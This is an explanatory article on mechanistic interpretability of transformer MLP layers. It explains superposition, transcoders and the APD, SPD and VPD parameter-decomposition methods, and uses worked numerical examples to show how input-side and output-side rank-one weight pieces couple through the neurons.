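# Joining rank-one weight subcomponents across the input and output matrices of an MLP

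## The two matrices of an MLP and two ways to take them apart

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining its weights and internal activity as well as its behaviour. In language models, much of this work concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. An MLP consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them.

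To understand an MLP layer, researchers break it into smaller parts in one of two ways. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves, and its recent versions split each of the two matrices separately. This leaves open which pieces of the first matrix work together with which pieces of the second. The question doesn't arise for a transcoder, a trained substitute for the whole layer, because each of its parts runs from the layer's input to its output.

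### What the layer computes

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). At each position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every attention layer and MLP reads this vector and adds its output to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position alone.

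Write x for the vector that the MLP receives. The layer computes

W_out σ(W_in x + b)

The MLP multiplies its input x by the input matrix W_in (the up-projection) and adds a bias vector b. The result has one entry for each hidden unit, or neuron, called the neuron's pre-activation. The nonlinearity σ acts on each entry separately, and the output matrix W_out (the down-projection) maps the resulting activations to a vector of the residual stream's width. Many models then add a second bias, which does not depend on x and can be left aside.

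Neuron space, the space of an MLP's hidden units, has more dimensions than the residual stream, typically four times as many according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a 67-million-parameter language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions and whose MLPs each have 3,072 neurons. In that model, W_in has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, and W_out has 768 rows and 3,072 columns.

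The most common choice for σ in small experiments is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The 67-million-parameter model uses GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines it as GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below z. Both functions multiply the pre-activation by a factor, which is zero or one for ReLU and rises smoothly from near zero to near one for GELU. GELU turns 3 into about 2.996 and 1 into 0.84, but it turns −1 into −0.16 and −3 into −0.004, so a neuron with a mildly negative pre-activation still has a small nonzero output. Without σ, the two matrices would reduce to the single matrix W_out W_in, and the layer could compute only a linear map.

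Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated MLP such as SwiGLU, which has a second input matrix whose outputs multiply those of the first. The plain two-matrix form is simpler to start with.

### Why a neuron is often not a mechanism

The same formula can be written neuron by neuron. Neuron n has one row of W_in, which determines what input activates it, and one column of W_out. The layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Geva and colleagues interpret the layer as a memory in which each row is a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and each column is a value that raises the probability of certain next tokens. If each neuron did one job, separating the MLP into its neurons would be enough to take it apart.

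There is some reason to expect each neuron to do a single job. σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes what *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it leaves the model's output unchanged.

In practice, though, many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents or computes more features than it has dimensions or neurons, with some interference between them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost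 at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

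An idealised pentagon shows how superposition works and when it fails. Five features have directions of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, the readout along its own direction is 1, the readouts along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and those along the two far ones are −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours, so only the right feature survives, at 0.69. If two non-neighbouring features are both present with strength 1, their sum points exactly along the direction of the feature between them. The readout then returns that absent feature and neither of the two present ones, so superposition is useful only when features seldom occur together.

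The toy networks could also compute in superposition, as well as store information in it. Some learned to take the absolute values of more inputs than they could have handled if each neuron had only one job. If large models do the same, a single computation is spread across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many computations.

How far this holds in real language models is less certain. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis there, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The result stated in the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* should temper the case against neurons, since sparse autoencoders are a standard tool for finding cleaner directions than neurons. Still, a neuron often does not correspond to one computation, which is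 reason enough for researchers to look for other units.

### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for those units inside the weight matrices. Its basic piece is a rank-one matrix, the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors. Take u = (3, 0, −1) and v = (1, 2). Their outer product has three rows and two columns:

- first row: 3, 6
- second row: 0, 0
- third row: −1, −2

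Every row of the matrix is a multiple of v, and every column is a multiple of u. To apply the matrix to an input x, take the dot product v·x and multiply u by it. For x = (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and the output is (12, 0, −4). For x = (2, −1), the dot product is 0, so the output is the zero vector. The matrix responds only to the component of its input along v, and its output always lies along u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes this in shorthand as reading along v and writing along u.

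Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix splits into one piece for each coordinate axis, or into one piece for each diagonal. It also splits into three pieces, along directions 120 degrees apart, although its rank is only two. Because of superposition, a matrix may handle more features than it has dimensions, and it may then need more pieces than its rank. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) and VPD, the method from the 2026 work on the 67-million-parameter model, both allow this. To choose among the possible splits, both methods train the pieces so that each input needs only a few of them.

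For the two matrices of an MLP the result is a pair of sums:

W_in = Σ u_i v_iᵀ and W_out = Σ p_j q_jᵀ

each up to a small remainder. A single piece of either matrix is a subcomponent. In an input-side subcomponent u_i v_iᵀ, the vector v_i reads the layer's input and u_i writes to the neurons. In an output-side subcomponent p_j q_jᵀ, the vector q_j reads the neurons and p_j writes the layer's output. In the 67-million-parameter model v_i and p_j therefore have 768 entries each, while u_i and q_j have 3,072. Neuron space is the only place where the two sides meet. The SPD authors leave the biases b whole and treat them as always in use.

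The SPD and VPD papers use U and V for the two vectors of a subcomponent in every matrix, with an index to identify the matrix. In their notation, q_j is a V and p_j is a U. A U writes to the neurons if it belongs to W_in and to the residual stream if it belongs to W_out.

The word "subcomponent" causes trouble as well. It suggests that the component is the matrix, which is wrong, as guydar, in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, a blog post on SPD, warns. A component is a vector in the space of all the network's parameters, possibly spanning several matrices, and Apollo Research, where the first of these methods began, describes it as meant to correspond to one specific mechanism. In that first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), components span all the matrices from the start. Only with SPD did the single-matrix pieces come first, with their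 assembly into components left for afterwards. (Cao and colleagues use "weight component" for a rank-one piece of one matrix, which elsewhere would be a subcomponent.)

### Replacing the layer with a transcoder

A transcoder leaves the original weights alone. It is a second, much wider layer that learns to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input, with only a few of its hidden units active at a time. Each hidden unit is a latent, and latent k contributes

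ReLU(e_k·x + b_k) d_k

to the output. The encoder vector e_k is its read direction, the number b_k sets its threshold, and the decoder vector d_k is its write direction. Suppose b_k is −2. An input with e_k·x = 1.5 leaves the latent at zero, and one with e_k·x = 2.5 makes it add half of d_k to the output. The transcoder's full output is the sum of these contributions plus a constant vector.

To train a transcoder, researchers run the original model on a large body of text and record the MLP's inputs and outputs. They then adjust all the e_k, b_k and d_k to minimize the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a poorer imitation of the MLP. Later variants replace the ReLU or the penalty with other ways of keeping most latents at zero, but each latent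 still has one read direction and one write direction.

Work on transcoders for language-model MLPs goes back to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Dunefsky and colleagues. They were motivated by the difficulty of tracing circuits, the chains of internal steps behind a given behaviour. An interpretable feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and following all of them through an MLP makes the circuit unmanageably large. A transcoder latent has one nonlinearity, between one read direction and one write direction.

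In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built on this with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 30 million latents for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prefer "feature" to "latent" because the unit performs computation as well as representing something.

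As guydar notes, a transcoder is itself a shallow MLP, so a latent is much like a neuron in a wider layer. But its weights are new, and because training compares only the outputs, the e_k and d_k need not correspond to anything in W_in and W_out. The VPD paper's main complaint about such methods is that an account in terms of latents is hard to relate to the parameters that do the computing. Subcomponents, by contrast, are parts of the real weights and add up to them.

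### What the split leaves undone

Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of VPD, uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example of something a model's weights might encode. Suppose one MLP looks this fact up. At the end of "The capital of France is", its input x contains a direction for this particular question, and the layer adds a direction that makes "Paris" more likely as the next token.

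In a transcoder, a single latent could do this. Its e_k would read the question and its d_k would write the answer, and the shared index k pairs them. Splitting W_in into rows and W_out into columns is also a rank-one decomposition, and each row is likewise paired with the column for the same neuron.

Subcomponents are not paired this way across the two matrices. An input-side subcomponent might read the question along v_i and raise the activity of forty neurons through u_i, all of which also serve other facts. An output-side subcomponent might read a pattern over the neurons along q_j and write the direction for "Paris" along p_j. The indices i and j don't link the two, because they come from separate sums that may have different numbers of terms, and reordering the terms of either sum leaves its matrix unchanged.

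The pieces also need not match one to one. An input-side piece that reads only "France" could feed output-side pieces for "Paris", "French" and "euro", and the model could also use the "Paris" piece to answer questions about the Eiffel Tower. It is then unclear whether "France to Paris" is a separate mechanism or part of a larger one. Any rule for joining the two sides must use information beyond the two sums, such as how strongly u_i and q_j overlap on the same neurons, or how often the model needs both pieces for the same input.

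## How the methods came to split each matrix separately

APD, the first of these methods, had no pairing problem because one component can hold both sides of an MLP mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Five months later, SPD replaced these components with single-matrix pieces, and VPD kept the change. The reasons for the change were APD's compute requirements and unstable training, not evidence that the two sides of an MLP work separately.

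### Components that span the whole network

Braun and colleagues look for components that are vectors in parameter space. They do so because training shapes the whole network as one such vector, and because a mechanism may be spread over many neurons and several layers. If the knowledge that the sky is blue depends on weights in three layers, a single component can contain all those weights.

Training has three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be simple. Training pursues the first aim by minimizing the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.

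For the second, APD estimates how much each component matters for an input. It runs the network and computes the gradient of each output, meaning how fast that output changes as each weight changes. The gradient's dot product with a component estimates how much removing the component would change the output. The root mean square of these estimates over all outputs is the component's attribution. APD then keeps only the k components with the highest attributions, adds them together and runs the network again with the result as its weights. Training adjusts the chosen components until this second run gives the same output as the first. (In practice k is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.)

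APD treats a component as simpler when the ranks of its matrices have a lower sum. Gradient descent can't minimize rank directly, so APD penalizes singular values instead. Any matrix can be split into perpendicular rank-one pieces, and the singular values are the strengths of those pieces. APD raises each singular value to a power p below 1 and adds up the results. With p = 0.5, a matrix with two singular values of 1 has a penalty of 2, while a rank-one matrix of the same overall size has a single singular value of 1.41 and a penalty of only 1.19.

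APD selects whole components, which favors putting pieces that work together into the same one. A single component that holds both the input side and the output side of the lookup for "Paris" takes up one of the k places instead of two. Braun and colleagues make the same argument in terms of description length. Picking one component out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so naming two pieces separately on every input takes 20. If the two are always active together, joining them into one component conveys the same information in 10 bits.

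### Why APD gave way to smaller pieces

The most obvious problem was memory. In the 67-million-parameter model, the possible units have very different sizes:

| Unit | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| APD component, counting only the two matrices of one MLP | 4,718,592 |
| One subcomponent of either matrix | 3,840 |
| One input-side and one output-side subcomponent | 7,680 |
| One transcoder latent | 1,536, plus a bias |

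The APD figure comes from two full matrices of 3,072 × 768 entries each. A subcomponent needs only two vectors, one of 768 entries and one of 3,072. A transcoder latent is even smaller, because both its vectors lie in the residual stream and it stores nothing about the original neurons.

A real APD component would also cover the attention layers and the other MLPs. Covering the 24 matrices that VPD decomposes in this model would take 28.3 million numbers per component, or about 28 billion for a thousand components. The 38,912 subcomponents that VPD starts with take about 121 million numbers in total. Braun and colleagues estimate that, in the very worst case, APD scales roughly with the square of the network's parameter count.

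Choosing k was also difficult. It stands for the number of mechanisms that a typical input uses, which nobody knows in advance for a language model, and setting it too high or too low gives bad components. Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning even for toy models. In one network whose weights they had set by hand, small changes to the settings led to very different results. A component that falls just below the cut-off at k on some input also receives no gradient from that input, so training can't correct a wrong choice there.

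Gradient-based attributions also predict the effect of removing a component poorly, and when they are wrong, APD trains the wrong components. Suppose one component adds 2 to a neuron's pre-activation and another subtracts 3. The total is −1, so ReLU outputs zero. A slight change to either component doesn't change that output, so both get an attribution of zero. Yet removing the second component would raise the neuron's activation to 2.

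However, none of these problems required separating the two sides of an MLP. Most of the memory goes to storing full matrices, and a component with one rank-one piece in each of the 24 matrices would need only 55,296 numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this option in the SPD paper, describing a subcomponent with "only one rank but across all matrices in all layers". It would keep the two sides together, but it would assume that each input direction pairs with exactly one output direction.

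They decomposed each matrix separately instead because they expected most mechanisms to have low rank and to occupy only some of the layers. guydar calls this a compromise, since the goal is to find the mechanisms of the whole network, not of single layers.

### How SPD trains the pieces

SPD starts with a set of random rank-one pieces for each matrix. As in APD, one loss trains the pieces to add up to their matrix. The rest of the method finds which pieces an input needs by ablating pieces (removing them fully or partly) and checking whether the output changes.

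Each piece has a causal importance on each input, a number from 0 to 1 that predicts how far the piece can be ablated without changing the network's output. A value of 0 means the piece can be ablated by any amount, 0.95 means by up to 5%, and 1 means not at all.

In SPD, each piece has its own very small neural network that makes this prediction. The network's only input is the dot product of the piece's read vector with the activations that reach the matrix. For an output-side piece, this dot product is the strength of the pattern q_j across the neurons. It doesn't identify which input-side pieces produced that pattern.

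SPD then tests the predictions. It multiplies each piece by an ablation mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where g is the causal importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. SPD adds the masked pieces of each matrix together, runs the network with the resulting weights and compares its final output with that of the original. For language models the comparison uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the outputs differ, training changes the pieces, the importances or both.

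Random masks are used because setting all the supposedly unneeded components to zero is too weak a test of whether they are needed, as Braun and colleagues had already explained. Suppose that 99 components are separate networks, each built for one task and unrelated to the original weights, and that a hundredth component is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the other 99. The components add up to the original weights, and on each task one of them gives the right output by itself, but they reveal nothing about how the original network works. Random masks can detect this because leaving half of the supposedly unneeded components in place is likely to make the output wrong.

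SPD runs a second version of the test that masks only one matrix at a time. This version is less noisy because every other matrix keeps its original weights, but SPD still makes the comparison at the network's final output.

Training could satisfy the losses described so far by giving every piece an importance of 1 on every input, so that nothing is ablated. The last loss prevents this by adding up all the importances, each raised to a power p. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. This raises the amount that an importance of 0.1 adds to the penalty from 0.01 to 0.40, so the penalty comes closer to a count of the pieces in use.

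These changes dealt with APD's main problems. SPD has no k to choose, uses actual ablations instead of gradient attributions, and gives almost every piece a gradient on every input. It also needs no penalty on rank. APD's rank penalty tended to shrink the components, which worked against the requirement that they add up to the weights.

### What VPD changed

SPD's importance networks were too simple for text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that they would have to give a piece the same importance at both occurrences of the word "bank" in a sentence, even if only the second occurrence matters much for the output. The paper made the importances depend on position as well.

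VPD goes further and uses one large transformer to predict all the importances at once. At each position in the text, the transformer receives the 27,648 activations that enter the 24 matrices, and it can also use information from earlier and later positions. The importance of an input-side piece can therefore depend on what happens in the neurons or several layers later. The predictor takes a lot of compute because, based on the dimensions in the VPD paper, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study.

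The predictor is powerful and could find patterns that the model itself never uses, but it only sets the lower limit of each mask. The model must still produce its output with its own nonlinearities and pieces of its own weights.

VPD takes its name from a change to the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that pieces trained only with random masks could still fail badly under particular combinations of ablations. VPD therefore adds a loss in which an optimizer chooses the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible.

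For example, suppose an input doesn't need 100 of the pieces, and half of them push some output up by 0.1 each while the other half push it down by 0.1 each. Their effects cancel when all of them are present, and random masks typically leave an error of about 0.3. An optimizer that removes only the pieces that push down produces an error of 5.

The same example shows how the test can be too strict. In a model that computes in superposition, unused mechanisms are expected to leave a little noise of this kind, and a decomposition shouldn't fail because an optimizer has aligned the noise. The method limits this by making the optimizer reuse its values of r. During training, the optimizer carries them over from one batch of text to the next and adjusts them three times per batch. For evaluation, it must find a single set that works against all the texts in a batch. Even so, the decomposition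 is only partly robust. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 steps of this optimization and 40 after 320.

VPD also differs in treating the part of each matrix that its pieces fail to capture as an extra piece whose importance is always 0. The pieces and this remainder add up to the matrix exactly, and the model must work with any fraction of the remainder left in. Because the remainder can have a rank above one, it could hide a complicated computation, so a separate loss keeps it small.

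A smaller correction concerns SPD's importances, which could fall slightly below zero. SPD had seemed to split mechanisms into too many pieces under a strong minimality penalty, and *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the announcement of VPD, attributes this to the negative importances.

### When one piece does two jobs

A single rank-one matrix can take part in two unrelated computations. For example, an input-side piece might have v = (1, −1) and u = (1, −1), with the input (1, 0) representing one feature and (0, 1) another. For the first feature, v·x is 1 and the piece writes (1, −1) to two neurons. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so only the first neuron is active. For the second feature, v·x is −1, the piece writes (−1, 1), and only the second neuron is active. The two neurons could have completely different effects on the MLP's output.

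In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report signs that some subcomponents in some of their decompositions took part in two unrelated computations, one when the subcomponent's dot product with the input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. A search for such a subcomponent's partners in the other matrix would find two unrelated groups.

More than two jobs are also possible. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a network that holds many small circuits but runs only one at a time. Each layer consists of blocks of neurons, and the active circuit passes its data back and forth between two of them. A large negative bias turns off every block except the one that should receive the data.

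The VPD paper describes a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21, where groups of eight circuits share the same origin or target neurons. If eight circuits read the same direction v and write along different directions u₁ to u₈, their sum is (u₁ + … + u₈)vᵀ, which also has rank one. A single piece can therefore write to all eight target blocks, while the biases keep seven of them inactive.

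Separating such circuits does not reduce the penalty on importances. Suppose two of them are each needed at 100 positions in a batch of text, but never both at the same position. One combined piece has an importance of 1 at 200 positions, so its penalty is 200. Two separate pieces have a penalty of 100 each, which also adds up to 200.

VPD breaks the tie with a frequency penalty. It multiplies each piece's total by log₂(1 + total), so the penalty grows slightly faster than the total. In the example, the combined piece has a penalty of 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. The two separate pieces together have a penalty of 2 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332, so splitting is now penalized less. VPD adds this penalty to the ordinary one, at half the weight.

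The frequency penalty doesn't lead to endless splitting, because the ablation test still applies. Splitting a piece that does only one job into two weaker copies doubles the penalty, because both copies are still needed at all 200 positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mainly by trial and error. They also justify the logarithm by arguing that a piece used more often needs more precise numbers to keep the total error low. They are not confident that the formula is the best choice, and they say there is still no general measure of how simple a piece is.

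The penalty also depends on the two jobs occurring at different times. One of VPD's authors, replying to a comment on its announcement, says that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every text.

### No loss identifies a partner

None of these losses pairs an input-side piece with an output-side piece. The loss on the remainder compares each matrix with its own pieces. The minimality and frequency penalties score each piece separately and add up the results. Only the reconstruction losses involve both matrices at once, and they measure only the final output. Reordering the output-side pieces therefore changes none of the losses, as long as each piece keeps its own importances.

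The final output does connect the two sides indirectly. Suppose again that one input-side piece responds to the question about France's capital and one output-side piece makes the model more likely to output "Paris". Halving the input-side piece weakens the pattern on the neurons, which makes "Paris" less likely. Halving the output-side piece also makes "Paris" less likely. The reconstruction losses therefore push both importances up on this question, and the minimality penalty pushes both down on a text about cooking. The two pieces end up with similar importances although no loss compares them. If the output-side piece also helps answer questions about the Eiffel Tower, its importance will be high on those questions too while the input-side piece's importance stays low, and no loss penalizes the difference.

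Because SPD and VPD run their test at the end of the network, information about an MLP's pieces has to come back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues see this as a weakness in larger models. Their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), compares the output of each matrix directly with that of its pieces, which gives a clearer signal about that matrix. Used alone, however, this comparison would remove the only connection that SPD and VPD have between the input and output matrices.

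The two matrices also have different positions in the network, which can affect how they split. In the discussion of SPD's announcement, *paper stochastic parameter decomposition*, a commenter explains that SPD leaves a matrix whole if the network uses it as a single linear map, and usually splits it into many pieces if a nonlinearity comes right after it. In an MLP, the nonlinearity comes right after W_in, while the output of W_out goes straight into the residual stream. So there is no reason to expect the same number of mechanisms in each matrix, and toy models give a clear example of a mismatch.

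The drawback of joining pieces only after training is that VPD has already tested them separately. Suppose that on some input one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5, so both pieces get an importance of 1. If they had belonged to one component from the start, a single mask would have scaled them together and the component's importance could have been 0. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters much in practice. They suggest that later methods could group the pieces during training and use the groups when masking.

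## How an input-side piece reaches an output-side piece through the neurons

To group pieces from the two matrices, researchers need to know how strongly each input-side piece affects each output-side piece. The input-side piece writes a pattern to the neurons and the output-side piece reads a pattern from them, so the effect depends on how much the two patterns overlap. It also depends on the nonlinearity, which can block part of what the input-side piece writes. Whether it does depends on every other piece that writes to the same neurons.

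### The coupling between two pieces

Consider first a layer with no nonlinearity and no bias. On input x, piece i of W_in writes (v_i·x) u_i to the neurons. Piece j of W_out takes the dot product of this with q_j, which gives (q_j·u_i)(v_i·x), and adds that multiple of p_j to the output. The layer's output is the sum over all pairs:

Σ p_j (q_j·u_i)(v_i·x)

The strength of each link, q_j·u_i, is the same for every input. A table of these strengths, computed once from the weights, would completely describe how the two sides connect.

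Now put the nonlinearity back. The factor by which it multiplies each neuron's pre-activation z can be thought of as a gate, which is either open (1) or closed (0) for ReLU and equals Φ(z) for GELU. The gate matrix D(x) has these factors on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the neurons' activations are D(x)(W_in x + b). Replacing both weight matrices with their sums of pieces gives the output as

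Σ p_j (q_jᵀ D(x) u_i)(v_i·x) + Σ p_j (q_jᵀ D(x) b)

The first sum runs over all pairs and the second over the output-side pieces. The formula is exact except for the small remainders of the two matrices, which can each be included as an extra piece.

The coupling from piece i to piece j on input x is q_jᵀ D(x) u_i. Each neuron contributes the product of three numbers to this sum: how strongly piece i writes to the neuron, how far the neuron's gate is open, and how strongly piece j reads from the neuron. In the 67-million-parameter model, the sum has 3,072 terms.

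D(x) makes this formula more complicated than the linear one, because a neuron's gate depends on its whole pre-activation, and every input-side piece can contribute to that. A third piece can therefore change the coupling between two others. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this as a worry about their own method, because each output-side piece takes input from many neurons, and each neuron may depend nonlinearly on all the input-side pieces.

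The size of a coupling also depends on how the vectors are scaled. Doubling u_i and halving v_i leaves the piece u_i v_iᵀ unchanged but doubles all its couplings. Comparing pairs fairly therefore requires the whole term, including v_i·x and the length of p_j.

### An example with three neurons

Take an MLP with two inputs, three neurons, ReLU and no bias. Its two input-side pieces read one input each, so v_1·x is the first input and v_2·x is the second. The other vectors are:

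- u_1 = (1, 1, 0) and u_2 = (0, 1, 1)
- q_1 = (½, ½, 0) and q_2 = (0, ½, ½)

The first piece of each matrix uses neurons 1 and 2, and the second piece of each uses neurons 2 and 3, so the pairs share neuron 2. The "first output" is the amount of p_1 that the layer writes.

At x = (1, 0), the pre-activations are (1, 1, 0). Neurons 1 and 2 are active, so the coupling from input-side piece 1 to output-side piece 1 is ½ + ½ = 1, and the first output is 1.

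At x = (1, −2), input-side piece 1 still writes (1, 1, 0), but input-side piece 2 now adds (0, −2, −2). The pre-activations are (1, −1, −2), so only neuron 1 is open. The coupling between input-side piece 1 and output-side piece 1 drops to 0.5, although neither piece has changed and the first input is the same.

| Input x | Pre-activations | Coupling from input-side piece 1 to output-side piece 1 | Coupling from input-side piece 2 to output-side piece 1 | First output |
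|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, −2) | 1, −1, −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At x = (1, −2), input-side piece 2 halves the first output, and it does so only by closing neuron 2. If the piece is removed, the pre-activations return to (1, 1, 0) and the first output rises from 0.5 to 1. The formula still gives the piece a contribution of zero, because neuron 2 is the only neuron it shares with output-side piece 1, and that neuron is closed. The gradient is also zero, because a slight change to the piece leaves neuron 2's pre-activation well below zero.

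The ablation tests in SPD and VPD can detect this because they run the neurons again after changing the pieces. When input-side piece 2 is multiplied by a mask m, neuron 2 has a pre-activation of 1 − 2m, so the neuron stays closed until m falls below 0.5. Ablating the piece has no effect until more than half of it is removed, so its correct causal importance on this input is 0.5.

With GELU, which the 67-million-parameter model uses, gates are never completely closed. One might hope that this would make the gradient more informative, but in this example it makes things worse. The table shows what happens to the first output at x = (1, −2) when input-side piece 2 is removed, and what the two estimates predict:

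| | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| First output before removal | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Change predicted with gates held fixed | 0 | +0.16 |
| Change predicted from the gradient | 0 | −0.08 |
| Actual change | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The gradient now has the wrong sign. GELU slopes slightly downwards at a pre-activation of −1, so the gradient implies that raising the pre-activation would lower the output, but the output rises once the pre-activation gets far enough above −1. The two estimates also differ under GELU because the gate is Φ(z), while the slope is Φ(z) plus another term. For ReLU, the gate and the slope are the same.

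Because pieces share gates, the effects of removing them individually also don't always sum to the output. In the ReLU version at x = (1, −2), removing input-side piece 1 lowers the first output by 0.5, and removing input-side piece 2 raises it by 0.5. These effects sum to zero, but the output is 0.5. At x = (1, 1), removing either piece closes no gate that affects the first output. Removing piece 1 lowers that output by 1 and removing piece 2 lowers it by 0.5, which sum to the output of 1.5.

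### When each piece has one partner

Pairing is easiest when each piece uses a single neuron. If u_i and q_j are each nonzero at only one neuron, their coupling is zero unless they share that neuron. If they do and no other input-side piece writes to it, the neuron's gate depends only on v_i·x and the bias, so the pair works like a transcoder latent.

Pieces that use several neurons can also pair one-to-one, as long as no two pairs share a neuron. The coupling between pieces from different pairs is then zero for any gate values, and no pair can change another's gates. Pair i adds a multiple of p_i that depends only on v_i·x.

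Such a pair can compute functions that a single transcoder latent can't. Suppose u = (1, 1), q = (1, −1), and the two neurons have biases of 0 and −1. When v·x is 0.5, the activations are 0.5 and 0, so the pair writes 0.5 p. When v·x is 3, the activations are 3 and 2, so the pair writes p. Its output grows as v·x rises from 0 to 1 and then stays constant. A transcoder would need two ReLU latents to do this, because the output of a single latent keeps growing once it passes its threshold.

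If there are more pairs than neurons, as superposition would suggest, the pairs cannot all use separate sets of neurons. A weaker condition is that the gates stay the same on all the inputs of interest, even after pieces are removed. The couplings are then fixed numbers, as in a linear layer, but a piece may still have several partners. In the three-neuron example with all gates open, each input-side piece has a coupling of 1 to one output-side piece and 0.5 to the other. For one-to-one pairing, the weaker couplings must also be close to zero.

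Some evidence suggests that gates often matter little in real models. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the inputs of an MLP and another on its outputs. They penalized the slopes connecting the two sets of latents, so that each output latent would depend on only a few input latents. They then lowered an input latent by 1, a large change given its median value of 2.5, and checked whether the slope predicted the change in an output latent. In one layer of the language model Pythia-410m, the prediction was almost exact for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. Many of the nonlinear links had a threshold below which the output latent didn't respond.

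The same may not be true of weight pieces, though if it were, a fixed table of couplings would be nearly enough. Farnik and colleagues tested latents, which are directions learned from activations, and their training made the links more linear than they are with ordinary sparse autoencoders. The training also pushed most slopes towards zero, so many of the successful predictions were probably of almost no change. Lowering a latent by 1 also often leaves more than half of it in place. In the three-neuron example, a change of that size to input-side piece 2 would leave neuron 2 closed and the first output unchanged.

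Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect limited interaction between pieces. Suppose one MLP both looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and does arithmetic with the months of the year. If the pieces for one task changed the gates that the other relies on, the model would give wrong answers, so training should prevent this. They expect more interaction among closely related pieces, and between the few pieces that are almost always in use and everything else. They also roughly measured the interactions in their model, but they don't rule out that these are very complicated.

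### When one output needs two inputs

The argument about interference applies to unrelated computations. Within a single computation, interaction at the neurons may be exactly what the layer is for. The simplest case is a neuron that computes a logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1:

ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)

With one input on, the pre-activation and the output are 0. With both inputs on, the output is 1. Removing either input-side piece then lowers the output to 0, so each piece seems responsible for the whole output. In the coupling formula, the two pieces contribute 1 each and the bias contributes −1, so part of the mechanism is in the bias, which SPD doesn't split.

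Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed an MLP that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. With 100 inputs, using one neuron per pair would take 4,950 neurons. Their design uses far fewer neurons, each with a bias of −1, and connects each input to a random subset of them. A neuron becomes active when at least two of its inputs are on. The output side reads the AND of inputs 3 and 8 by averaging the activations of the neurons connected to both.

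If few inputs are on at a time, other inputs rarely disturb this average. With m inputs, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy then grows only as a power of log m, although the number of ANDs grows as m².

The design has one input-side piece for each input and one output-side piece for each AND. Each output-side piece needs two input-side pieces, and with 100 inputs, each input-side piece feeds 99 output-side pieces, so no one-to-one pairing can describe the design. The fixed product q_j·u_i is also misleading. It equals 1 between input 3 and each of its 99 ANDs, but all 99 outputs are zero when only input 3 is on.

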